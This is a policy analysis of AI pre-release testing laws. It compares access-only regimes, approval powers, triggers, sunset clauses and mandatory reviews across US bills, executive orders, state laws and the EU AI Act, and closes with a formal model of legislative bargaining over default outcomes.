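# Escalation triggers, sunset clauses and mandatory reviews in AI testing laws

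## Why a testing law without approval power may stay that way

In pre-release testing, government officials examine a new AI model before its developer offers it to the public. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Department of Commerce, does this testing. CAISI has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024 and had added Google, Microsoft and xAI by May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Testers try to find out whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into computer networks or guide someone through making a pathogen. They also check how well the developer's safeguards work.

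In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that sets up a voluntary federal review of new models. A developer can opt out without penalty, and officials get no authority to delay or block a release, as the law firm Fenwick explains in *What the new AI executive order means for businesses that use AI*. A month earlier, Ball and Frazier (2026) had argued in *Kicking the Tires* that the administration lacks the legal authority to make such vetting mandatory. If they are right, compulsory testing needs an act of Congress.

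Several members of Congress and some developers want an AI testing law, but they disagree about what should follow from a bad result. Under one kind of law, the government can only test a model and report what it found. Legislators may pass such a law as a first step and then never return to it. Drafters can try to guard against that by including provisions in the original law that later activate a stronger power, end the law, or require an evaluation.

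### Access, penalties and approval

People often conflate three legal powers when they discuss "mandatory testing". With a power of access, an agency can require a developer to let it test a finished model before release. With a power to punish refusal, it can fine a developer who says no. With approval power, it can forbid the release, delay it or attach conditions if it dislikes what the tests found. An *access-only regime* has the power of access and often the power to punish refusal, but not approval power.

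The distinction between testing and approval is less clear when a law forbids release until the developer has submitted the model. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a Senate bill of this sort, which would require developers to disclose their systems to a federal programme before deployment. Such a ban can stop a release, but only as a severe penalty for withholding something. A developer who hands everything over may release the model however alarming the test results are.

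The clearest access-only proposal is OpenAI's. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls for mandatory CAISI evaluation of the most capable models, once the agency has the staff and expertise for it. CAISI would recommend safeguards, and the developer would decide whether to release. If CAISI missed its statutory deadline, the developer could release without penalty. In a commentary of the same title for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points out that this deadline makes the requirement binding only as far as CAISI can keep up with every release. An understaffed agency would therefore lose even its access to the models it couldn't evaluate in time.

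Access to models for testing still has some value without the power to block their release. OpenAI proposes requiring developers to publish the findings and explain how they responded, and barring federal agencies from using unevaluated frontier systems. Courts and customers would then know if a developer had released a model against CAISI's advice. Much of the dispute is about how far that would restrain a company competing with its rivals.

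Some proposals leave the third power undecided. In October 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework that includes continuous government and third-party testing and "heightened review" for systems with dangerous capabilities. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports a committee aide as saying that the enforcement mechanism would emerge in later discussions. Until it does, it is unclear whether heightened review would lead to a decision about a system or only to a more detailed report.

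### The hypothesis of persistence

The first reason an access-only law may stay access-only is that adding approval power later takes a new statute. That requires a majority in the House, usually 60 of 100 votes in the Senate to end debate, and either the President's signature or a two-thirds vote of both chambers to override a veto. Only 27 bills became law in 2023, according to Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* (2026), an essay on keeping regulatory options open. The White House is another obstacle. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described President Trump in September as still opposed to regulation.

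Keeping the existing law is much easier than changing it, because opponents of a change only need to block it at one stage, while its supporters have to win at all of them. If a proposal must clear five stages (a committee and a floor vote in each chamber, then the President) and has an independent 80% chance at each, it would become law about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The true figure is higher because one party often controls several stages, so their outcomes are not independent.

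A bill to grant approval power can easily stall without any senator having to vote against it, as one did in the autumn of 2026. On 14 September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that Senate negotiators were drafting a power to block unsafe models, which companies could challenge in federal court. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, had already cancelled one markup (the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it). Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill and that the committee would not act before the November election. By Stan's account, though, the main dispute was over who should run the safety tests, so the episode is poor evidence of how much support approval power has.

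A testing law may also stay without approval power because developers and the agency adapt to it, though this part of the argument is more speculative. Once the law is in force, developers plan their releases around it and the agency hires people who run tests. Licensing requires other skills, such as writing decisions that survive in court. Winter and Bullock stress that recruiting experts and setting up secure testing take years, and that regulatory regimes are stickier and more path-dependent than people expect. Khan observes that developers have the model access, methods and technical talent that evaluation requires, and that the government currently does not. An agency that relies on companies for all of these has something to lose by asking for the power to refuse them approval. This last inference is plausible, but no one has yet seen it happen with AI.

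Political pressure for AI regulation comes in bursts. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding federal standards, basing their case on that summer's incidents with AI agents and on whistleblower accounts. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, called the window open "for now". If Congress passes an access-only law during such a burst, the next one may be years off, and opponents of a stronger law will be able to say that Congress has already dealt with the problem.

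The hypothesis is contentious on that final point, which has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that access-only laws persist because laws in general do. This is probably true, but the absence of a law persists for the same reasons, so the weak version gives advocates of approval power no reason to oppose an access-only bill. The strong version is that passing an access-only law makes approval power less likely than having no law would. MIRI's commentator expects the opposite, that tests will give Congress the understanding it needs to act.

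There is also evidence against persistence. Between June and September 2026, OpenAI moved from a blueprint that gave CAISI no power to block anything to calling for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Lehane also endorsed state bills that the company had earlier declined to back, citing the recent jump in capabilities. Positions can evidently change within months when the technology does. Persistence is therefore a hypothesis, and because no federal AI testing law has a record to consult, it has to be tested on older statutes covering banking, the environment, health and security. The hypothesis would fail if legislatures regularly strengthened information-gathering laws that had no built-in prompt, such as a sunset clause or mandatory review. It would matter little to a drafter if laws with such prompts proved just as static.

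### Three devices

A *trigger* is a condition written into the law that activates a power or duty when it is met. An invented example:

> If CAISI finds that a model can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon, the Secretary of Commerce may forbid its release until the developer's safeguards prevent this.

With the trigger, legislators vote on the power now, but it takes effect only if the finding is made, so nobody has to assemble a new majority in the middle of a crisis. Winter and Bullock recommend conditional rules of this type, under the name "if-then commitments", as one way of keeping regulation flexible. But supporters still need a majority today, and they are betting that some opponents will accept a power that may never be used.

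A *sunset clause* ends a law, or part of one, on a set date unless the legislature renews it:

> This Act ceases to have effect on 31 December 2029,  
> unless Congress extends it by law before that date.

A law normally stays in force if legislators do nothing, but under a sunset clause it expires unless its supporters build a majority to renew it. The Cato Institute notes that the draft Great American AI Act puts a three-year sunset on all its CAISI provisions. A sunset is risky for anyone who hopes to move on to approval power, because a deadlocked Congress would leave the country with no testing law at all.

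A *mandatory review* obliges someone to evaluate the law by a set date and report the result:

By 30 June 2028, the Comptroller General must evaluate the testing programme and report to Congress on whether to strengthen, keep or repeal it.

A review only gives the legislature information, which may not lead to any change. Frazier reports in *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI* that nine US agencies examined more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006 and changed very little. A later study of hundreds of reviews by 22 agencies found that they revised, clarified or removed text 90% of the time. Even that higher figure overstates how well reviews would work for a statute, because the agencies could amend their own regulations, whereas Congress is free to ignore a report on a statute.

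### Three aims

Which device a drafter reaches for depends on what the drafter fears, and the people now arguing over testing laws fear different things.

Some people want a testing law to gain approval power as the risk grows. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, asks for legal authority to block or deter deployments that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. The authority would cover only very large models from very large companies and would be backed by fines tied to global revenue. Anthropic adds that policymakers could begin with a lighter approach and adapt it as capabilities advance and the evaluators mature. Triggers appeal to supporters of this view because they can accept a law that starts with access alone if the next step is already enacted. Anthropic has a stake in the outcome, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*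 (2026) predicted accusations that the company wants strict rules to lock in its own dominance.

Others want the law to end if it proves useless. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, makes this case most explicitly. He too starts from the persistence of laws, but he fears that nobody will remove a bad one. His usual example is the requirement that truck drivers set out warning triangles around a stopped truck, which makes little sense for a truck without a driver. This one example doesn't show how often legislatures fail to repeal outdated laws. Frazier's *Avoiding Policy Malpractice in the Age of AI*, written after Congress declined to impose a moratorium on state AI laws, proposes that AI statutes expire after a period such as two years unless legislators renew them. Frazier acknowledges that legislators may promise a faithful review to win over opponents and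 then let the temporary law become permanent, and that a vague sunset clause leaves companies unsure whether the rules will last.

The third aim is to keep the law access-only permanently while correcting its details. OpenAI's June blueprint comes closest to this. The company argued that a new agency should first build expertise and credibility, and that several sources of evaluation are better than a single gatekeeper. Concern about state power also supports this aim. Winter and Bullock, who favour building up the government's capacity, cite the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic as a case in which officials appear to have used emergency powers against a company over lawful positions it took in a contract negotiation. A power to block releases could be abused in the same way.

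Few people, however, defend access-only testing as a permanent principle. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right "starting point" for a technology that outpaces prescriptive rules, and OpenAI wanted CAISI to be able to take on new responsibilities as risks become clearer. A drafter who does see access-only testing as permanent would want reviews that lead to better tests and realistic deadlines, and would see little reason to set an end date for the agency that runs the tests.

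## What current AI laws and bills already provide

By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law on testing the most capable AI models, though members had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers, as Bullis (2026) noted in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee in the House by mid-September, but none had reached the floor.

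Any of these bills that have not passed when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, though their sponsors can reintroduce them in the next Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet*, an issue of the AI newsletter Transformer, predicts that Democrats will control that Congress (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), so the bills are best read as drafts for 2027.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

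The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) is the bill closest to a pure access-only regime. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it on 29 September 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee. Its stated purpose is to give Congress test data for later decisions about regulation, and its sponsors meant it as a first step.

Section 3 applies to any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or individual calculations. The Secretary of Energy, who would run the testing programme, may propose a different definition by rule, but it takes effect only once a joint resolution approving it becomes law. A joint resolution follows the same route as an ordinary statute, and the bill has no fast-track procedure to get one out of committee or onto the floor. If developers learned to build dangerous systems with half as much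 computation, those systems would stay outside the law until Congress acted. Congress would also have to act to exempt harmless systems that crossed the threshold as computation became cheaper.

**What a developer must do.** Anyone who takes steps to begin a training run above the threshold already counts as a covered developer. Section 4 requires covered developers to participate in the programme and hand over the materials the Secretary requests, which may include source code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Nobody may deploy a covered system without complying with both duties. "Deploy" means giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so a company may still use an untested system internally. The fine for a violation is at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit, and a company that uses its system only internally still owes it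 for failing to participate.

This ban does not depend on test results. The Department of Energy would send the developer a formal report on the risks it found and recommend ways to contain them. The public might never hear of the report, since the tests are classified and no clause requires anyone to publish the findings. These disclosure terms are weaker than those in OpenAI's access-only proposal, which requires publication.

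S. 2938 is vague about what participation means. The programme must "offer" testing, but no clause fixes when a test begins or how long it may take. A developer could argue that enrolling and answering requests is enough. The Department could reply that a developer hasn't participated until the tests are finished, in which case a slow tester would delay releases despite having no power to refuse them. OpenAI's blueprint addresses this by setting a deadline after which the developer may release its system.

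**The dates.** Section 5 sets a timetable that runs from enactment:

- within 90 days, the Secretary establishes the programme;
- within 360 days, the Secretary sends Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight;
- at least once a year after that, the Secretary updates the plan and sends it again;
- after seven years, the programme terminates unless Congress renews it.

In the plan, the Secretary must recommend standards, certification procedures and "licensing requirements" based on the test data, and may suggest a new agency to administer them. The programme must also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. If the Secretary takes the full 90 days to set up the programme, 270 days remain to hire evaluators, test models and write these proposals. The bill authorises no money for this work.

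A Secretary who kept to the timetable would send Congress the original plan and six updates before the programme ended. Congress would not have to vote on any of them, hold a hearing or explain why it had done nothing. The plan fully qualifies as a mandatory review, and its contents are more detailed than most.

The seven-year end date applies to "the program", but not to section 4, which contains the duty to participate and the ban on deployment. If Congress fails to renew the programme, section 4 read literally would forbid every new release above the threshold, because no developer can participate in a programme that no longer exists. The law could also be read as ending the duty along with the programme. A court would probably choose this second reading, since it is hard to believe that Congress would ban all frontier AI by letting a testing programme expire. But a company with a finished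 model would not want to risk a fine of $1 million a day by relying on that reading. The same problem arises at the start, because section 4 applies from the day of enactment and the programme may not exist for another 90 days.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026 with two further sponsors from each party, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill would let the government stop a model, but would leave most of the checking to private assessors called independent verification organisations. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license them.

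A developer's duties grow with its size. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on it at or before release. That count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward), which S. 2938 does not mention. A developer is *large* if it has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. It must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, register with the Under Secretary and pay for an independent audit every year. A developer is *very large* if the figures are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, and it must let a licensed verification organisation assess it at least every six months.

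#### Thresholds that can only rise

The Under Secretary may change all of these thresholds by regulation, but only upwards, so the changes can only narrow the law's coverage. Every two years the Under Secretary must decide whether an increase is warranted and publish the reasons. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes this power as calibrated to reach the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. However, one factor the Under Secretary must weigh is progress in algorithmic efficiency. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less computation, which is a reason to lower the computing threshold, and only Congress could do that. The sponsors may have ruled out reductions by regulation to assure small companies that an official could not bring them under the law later.

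#### A duty that may never start

The assessment duty for very large developers begins one year after the Under Secretary first licenses a verification organisation with room for a client, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as very large, whichever is later. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules. The bill sets no fallback date, so late rules could delay the duty, and if no applicant is good enough to be licensed, the largest companies will never owe an assessment.

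Once the duty applies, an assessor that finds a weakness recommends a correction. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the assessor then gives an opinion on whether that is adequate. The bill lists fines for failing to answer, blocking access and misleading the Under Secretary, but none for declining the recommended correction. The Under Secretary's regulations might require developers to make the correction. Without that requirement, this part of the bill works much like an access-only law, with private assessors in place of government testers.

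#### Emergency orders

Section 8 goes further by allowing the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model if the Secretary finds that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This is a limited form of approval power as defined here, because developers may release models without asking and the government has to step in to stop them.

The scope of the Secretary's power depends on the meaning of "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve help with a weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape from human control. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending". Taken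 literally, this means the risk must be present, but the disaster need not be close. A Secretary could then act against a model that gave substantial new help with a pathogen, even if nobody was known to be planning an attack. A developer would argue that this reading makes the word "imminent" meaningless. Under the literal reading, the power would cover most of what advocates of approval want, while a stricter reading would limit it to rare emergencies. The bill leaves the first Secretary who uses the power, and the first judge who reviews that use, to choose between these readings.

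The procedure has two stages, a provisional order and a final order, and the deadlines are tight. Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March, based on a preliminary determination. The developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must then decide by 10 April. The provisional order lapses on 15 April at the latest. To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary must make a full written finding and issue a final order in the five days before it lapses.

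If the Secretary misses that date, the power to issue a final order lapses. The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional order is in effect, and may not issue a second provisional order without materially different facts. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but must make a new finding for each renewal. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which may set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The penalty for violating an order is up to $10 million a day, and a person who does so wilfully faces up to ten years in prison.

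A private assessor that concludes a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary does not have to issue an order in response, or explain a decision not to issue one.

Section 8 would also be the only means by which any federal official, including the President, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect developers from improvised uses of emergency powers, such as those Winter and Bullock worry about. But if the courts read "imminent" narrowly, the executive could not use another statute to restrict a model on the same ground.

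#### Reports, and no end date

The Act would require several reports to Congress. The Secretary must send four committees a copy of each emergency order within three days and a report on the use of the emergency power every six months. From January 2028, the Under Secretary must report every year on safety incidents. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, must report every year on the market for verification organisations and recommend ways to protect their independence. None of these reports has to address whether the Act as a whole is too weak or too strong.

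The FRONTIER Act has no sunset clause, although individual orders under it expire. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, called the bill "only the first step" when it was introduced, but the text doesn't require Congress to revisit the issue. A month later he was pressing for a committee markup in September and for new language on containing models. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, linked his request to an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. This is some evidence that an incident can prompt legislators to reopen a text without a formal trigger, though a bill is far easier to change than a law.

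The pre-emption clause, which would make federal law override state law, has no end date either. Under section 9, no state could adopt or enforce new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting for catastrophic risk. The clause appears to bar even state rules that make "other approval" a condition of release, so a state could not add the licensing that the federal law lacked. Trahan's office says the clause targets the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

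Trahan has since revised the bill. According to Hashim and colleagues, the December version still relies on independent verifiers and lets the government block dangerous models. It no longer pre-empts stronger state laws, and it contains no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte was still in talks with Trahan and had not formally joined the bill.

### Drafts and proposals around the two bills

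The FRONTIER Act grew out of a wider discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reported that the draft would have codified existing federal programmes. Its approach to pre-emption was very different from the FRONTIER Act's. According to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), it would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Its provisions on CAISI also had a three-year sunset. If both periods ran from enactment and Congress took no further action, the federal testing provisions would expire at about the same time as the states regained their powers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted a safety group's complaint that the plan did too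 little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft would also have extended an older law on sharing cybersecurity information through fiscal 2035, so its drafters had no general preference for short terms.

Bipartisan Senate talks in September 2026 between John Thune, the majority leader, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar produced no published text. The senators were discussing a "duty of care" requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophe. The Commerce Secretary could ask a company for proof that it was taking reasonable steps, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. There would also have been a power to block releases, though Stan reported that its extent was still under discussion. Without a text, it is unclear whether the senators had considered a sunset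 or a review.

Senator Cantwell's October framework is a set of principles, not a bill, but it is stronger than the phrase "continuous testing" suggests. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) states that developers should not release a covered model until an independent audit has confirmed that it meets federal standards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that houses CAISI, would write those standards. An auditor could then stop a release by refusing to confirm compliance, even if no official had the power to stop it. The framework's "heightened review" could be developed into a capability trigger, and it extends to systems that could improve themselves in ways that bypass safety controls. NIST would update the standards "regularly", but a drafter would have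 to specify a date.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, attaches the heaviest consequence to a list of capabilities. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits. A critical article in Reason magazine that November argued that the ban would criminalise AI that already exists. S. 2938 has a similar list, which defines superintelligence by long autonomous operation in open-ended settings, performance at or above the human level in most domains, and a potential capacity to modify itself in ways that could escape human control. If there were signs that such a system was coming, S. 2938 would have the Department prepare assessments and options for Congress rather than ban the system.

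Two more proposals appeared in early December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing regime requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release and before internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues, who plainly favour strong regulation, consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest current bill but see its timing as its biggest problem. The Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months.

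On that timing, the Secretary would gain the power to halt under SAFE first, and for about a year and a half would have to use it without most of the testing system that is supposed to inform it. People usually imagine the reverse for a testing law, with the government testing first and gaining the power to refuse later. The draft evidently rests on a judgment that waiting for the tests is riskier than acting on thin evidence, while an access-only law rests on the opposite judgment.

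### What is already in force

#### Federal arrangements

Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on voluntary review, is the main federal instrument. Officials use classified benchmarks to decide which models to ask for, and developers who agree share those models for up to 30 days. Of the federal texts, only this one selects models by measured ability rather than by computation or company size. Officials can adjust the benchmarks without waiting for Congress, but outsiders cannot see what the threshold is, whether it has changed, or whether a particular model crossed it. Any President can revoke the order, so it can end without a sunset clause. The accord that followed in September 2026 is also voluntary for companies.

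Practice may have moved beyond these texts. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. They also remark that Schiff's licensing bill would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If that is accurate, developers were already treating federal approval as necessary, although the June order gives officials no authority to withhold it. The remark is a single sentence in a newsletter and doesn't explain what would happen to a company that went ahead without approval. Still, it suggests that an access-only arrangement can become more than that, and this one may have done so within six months without a vote in Congress. Informal pressure of this kind can also disappear just as quickly, and courts have no statute against which to check it.

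#### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents. It doesn't give the state a right to test a model before release, so it falls short even of an access-only regime. Its updating mechanism is a modest one. By 1 January 2027, and annually after that, the state's Department of Technology must assess technical developments and recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The starting threshold is again 10²⁶ operations. Any change has to be passed by the legislature. The first recommendations are due within weeks, and the response to them will be early evidence of whether lawmakers act on such advice.

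New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is also mainly about disclosure. It creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services and requires that office to publish annual reports. Trahan's office describes both laws and Illinois SB 315 as closely related, and because of that similarity, one federal pre-emption clause could displace all three.

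#### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has the most developed set of adjustment clauses. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission can raise or lower this threshold through a *delegated act*, a rule it makes under authority granted by the main law. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects within a set period, normally three months. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or reach are comparable.

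The delegated authority has its own sunset clause. Under Article 97, it lasts five years from August 2024 and is then automatically extended for another five unless Parliament or the Council opposes this. The Commission must report on how it has used the authority nine months before each period ends. By contrast, the programme under S. 2938 ends unless Congress renews it.

The EU AI Act gives the Commission more than access to models. Under Article 92 the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, and under Article 93 it can require the provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the market. The text uses the word "request", but a provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers began to apply in August 2026, although the EU has postponed some of the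 Act's other dates. Providers don't need a licence before release, so the regulator has to find a problem and intervene, as with the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders.

Article 112 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to evaluate the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that, and to propose amendments where appropriate. Only the Commission can formally propose most EU legislation, so the body that reviews the Act can also start the process of changing it. The Comptroller General has no such role in the United States. But four years is a long interval for AI, and "where appropriate" leaves the Commission free to propose nothing.

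### The texts side by side

| Text | Status, early December 2026 | Power over a release | Triggers, end dates and reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 (Hawley-Blumenthal) | Introduced September 2025, referred to committee | Access-only; ban for not participating | Plan within 360 days, updated yearly; programme ends after 7 years |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Introduced July 2026; since revised by Trahan | Emergency orders | Finding of imminent catastrophic risk; thresholds reviewed every 2 years; no end date |
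| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Codifies existing programmes | CAISI provisions and pre-emption end after 3 years |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced September 2026 | Outright prohibition | List of precursor traits |
| Cantwell framework | Principles, October 2026 | No release before an independent audit | Heightened review for dangerous capabilities |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, December 2026 | Commerce Secretary can block | Halting orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |
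| MONITOR Act | Introduced December 2026 | Licence needed before release | Approval is the basic rule |
| Executive Order 14409 | In force | None; voluntary access | Classified benchmarks select models |
| California SB 53 | In force | None; disclosure | Yearly advice on definitions from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | None; disclosure | Annual reports by an oversight office |
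| EU AI Act | In force, with some dates postponed | Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Adjustable threshold; full review by August 2029, then every 4 years |

Only S. 2938 is strictly an access-only regime. The state laws require less than access, and access under the federal order is voluntary. The newest federal proposals all include, from the start, some power to stop a model. If the next Congress enacted one of them, a provision for escalating from access to approval would be largely unnecessary. Such provisions matter if these proposals fail and their sponsors have to settle for testing alone, which remains quite possible because the President still opposed regulation in September.

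Neither of the two older bills is a complete model. S. 2938 has an end date and a yearly review, but nothing in it activates a stronger power, however bad the test results are. The July FRONTIER Act has a trigger that activates a real power, but it has no end date and requires no review of the whole act.

The texts also differ over who can bring a new kind of model under the law. Suppose a developer trains a dangerous model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Under S. 2938, the Secretary of Energy could propose a wider definition, but Congress and the President would have to approve it. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could only raise the threshold, so could not extend the law to this model. California's Department of Technology could recommend a change to the legislature. In Europe, the model would already be above the threshold, and if it were not, the Commission could designate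 it without new legislation.

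## Choosing what happens if the legislature does nothing

If Congress passed both bills and then did nothing, S. 2938's testing programme would end and the July FRONTIER Act would continue unchanged. Neither bill uses the remaining option, in which a stronger power takes effect on a set date unless Congress acts first.

A testing law can have one of three defaults. Suppose Congress enacts a law in 2027 with a date of 1 July 2030, then takes no further action by that date. Under *lapse*, developers no longer have to give the government access after that date. Under *continuation*, they still do, and nothing else changes. Under *escalation*, a dormant approval power takes effect, and the government can refuse a release.

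A drafter should first decide what happens if the legislature does nothing, because that default determines who has to assemble a majority. If the testing requirement lapses by default, its supporters need a majority by July 2030 to keep it. If it continues, anyone who wants to change it needs a majority. If it escalates to approval power, the opponents of that power need a majority to stop it. The default matters even if Congress acts, because it affects what legislators will accept in a bargain.

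### Bargaining with a gatekeeper

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) presents a simple economic model of such bargains. An official who wants to spend as much as possible has the sole power to propose a budget, which voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, a fallback budget fixed by law applies. The worse the fallback is for the voters, the larger the budget the official can get them to approve.

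Romer and Rosenthal's example was Oregon, where a school district's fallback budget depended on a figure from 1916. In many districts the fallback was zero. They predicted that those districts would end up with larger school budgets than districts with a generous fallback, other things being equal, because their voters would accept a large budget rather than have none.

In Congress, the closest equivalent to such an official is a committee chair or majority leader who decides which bills get a vote. That person may want less regulation than most members do, so the argument from the school case often applies in reverse.

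Suppose 0 stands for no testing law, 3 for access-only and 8 for approval power. Other numbers are compromises. A law at 4 might add a duty to publish test findings and respond to them, and one at 6 might let officials stop a release only in an emergency. The median legislator, whose vote decides a simple majority, prefers a law at 6 and judges every law by its distance from 6. The gatekeeper makes one offer, and the median legislator accepts it if it is no worse than the default.

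Start with a gatekeeper who wants 3, an access-only law.

- **Lapse.** The default is 0, which is six steps from 6. The median legislator will accept anything up to six steps away, from 0 to 12. The gatekeeper offers 3 and gets it.
- **Continuation.** The default is 3, which the gatekeeper already likes. There is no offer, and the law stays at 3.
- **Escalation.** The default is 8, two steps from 6, so the median legislator will accept anything from 4 to 8. An offer of 3 would fail. The gatekeeper offers 4, which is exactly as good as the default, and the outcome is 4.

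A gatekeeper who wants 0 offers nothing under lapse, and the law ends. Under continuation, the law stays at 3 because the median legislator would reject anything lower. Under escalation, this gatekeeper's best available offer is again 4. The table adds a gatekeeper who wants 10, which might mean requiring a licence to train large models at all.

| Default | Median legislator accepts | Gatekeeper wants 0 | Gatekeeper wants 3 | Gatekeeper wants 10 |
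|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lapse (0) | 0 to 12 | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| Continuation (3) | 3 to 9 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Escalation (8) | 4 to 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Advocates of approval power may find the escalation row disappointing. If the gatekeeper is hostile, a law that provides for 8 produces only 4. Escalation still helps advocates because it forces opponents to offer something, but they are unlikely to get the power written into the statute.

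The last column is Romer and Rosenthal's own case, in which the gatekeeper wants more than the median, and here lapse gives the most extreme result. Romer and Rosenthal warned that the sunset bills then before Congress could backfire in this way, because legislators unwilling to let a programme disappear might approve whatever its agency proposed. Someone who wants a testing law to expire if it proves useless should therefore worry about who will control the renewal bill in 2030, which nobody will know in 2027.

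In every row, the outcome is at most as far from 6 as the default is. If the default were exactly 6, the gatekeeper could not move the outcome away from it. A very harsh default can leave its drafters with a weaker law than they wanted. If the default were 10, the median legislator would accept anything from 2 to 10, and a gatekeeper who wanted no law could get 2, which is weaker than access-only. If it were 12, the same gatekeeper could get outright repeal. This is a reason to fix the drafting problem in S. 2938. Read literally, the bill would ban all new releases above its threshold once the testing programme ended, and legislators might accept almost anything to escape that ban.

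The result also depends heavily on where the median legislator is. If the median is at 5, a default of 8 is three steps away, so a gatekeeper who wants 0 can get 2, when continuation would have kept the law at 3. The break-even point for the median is 5.5, halfway between access-only and approval power. An escalation clause therefore helps its supporters against this gatekeeper only if the median legislator in 2030 is closer to approval than to access alone. The Senate talks in the autumn of 2026 never reached a vote, so they give little indication of whether the median is likely to be there.

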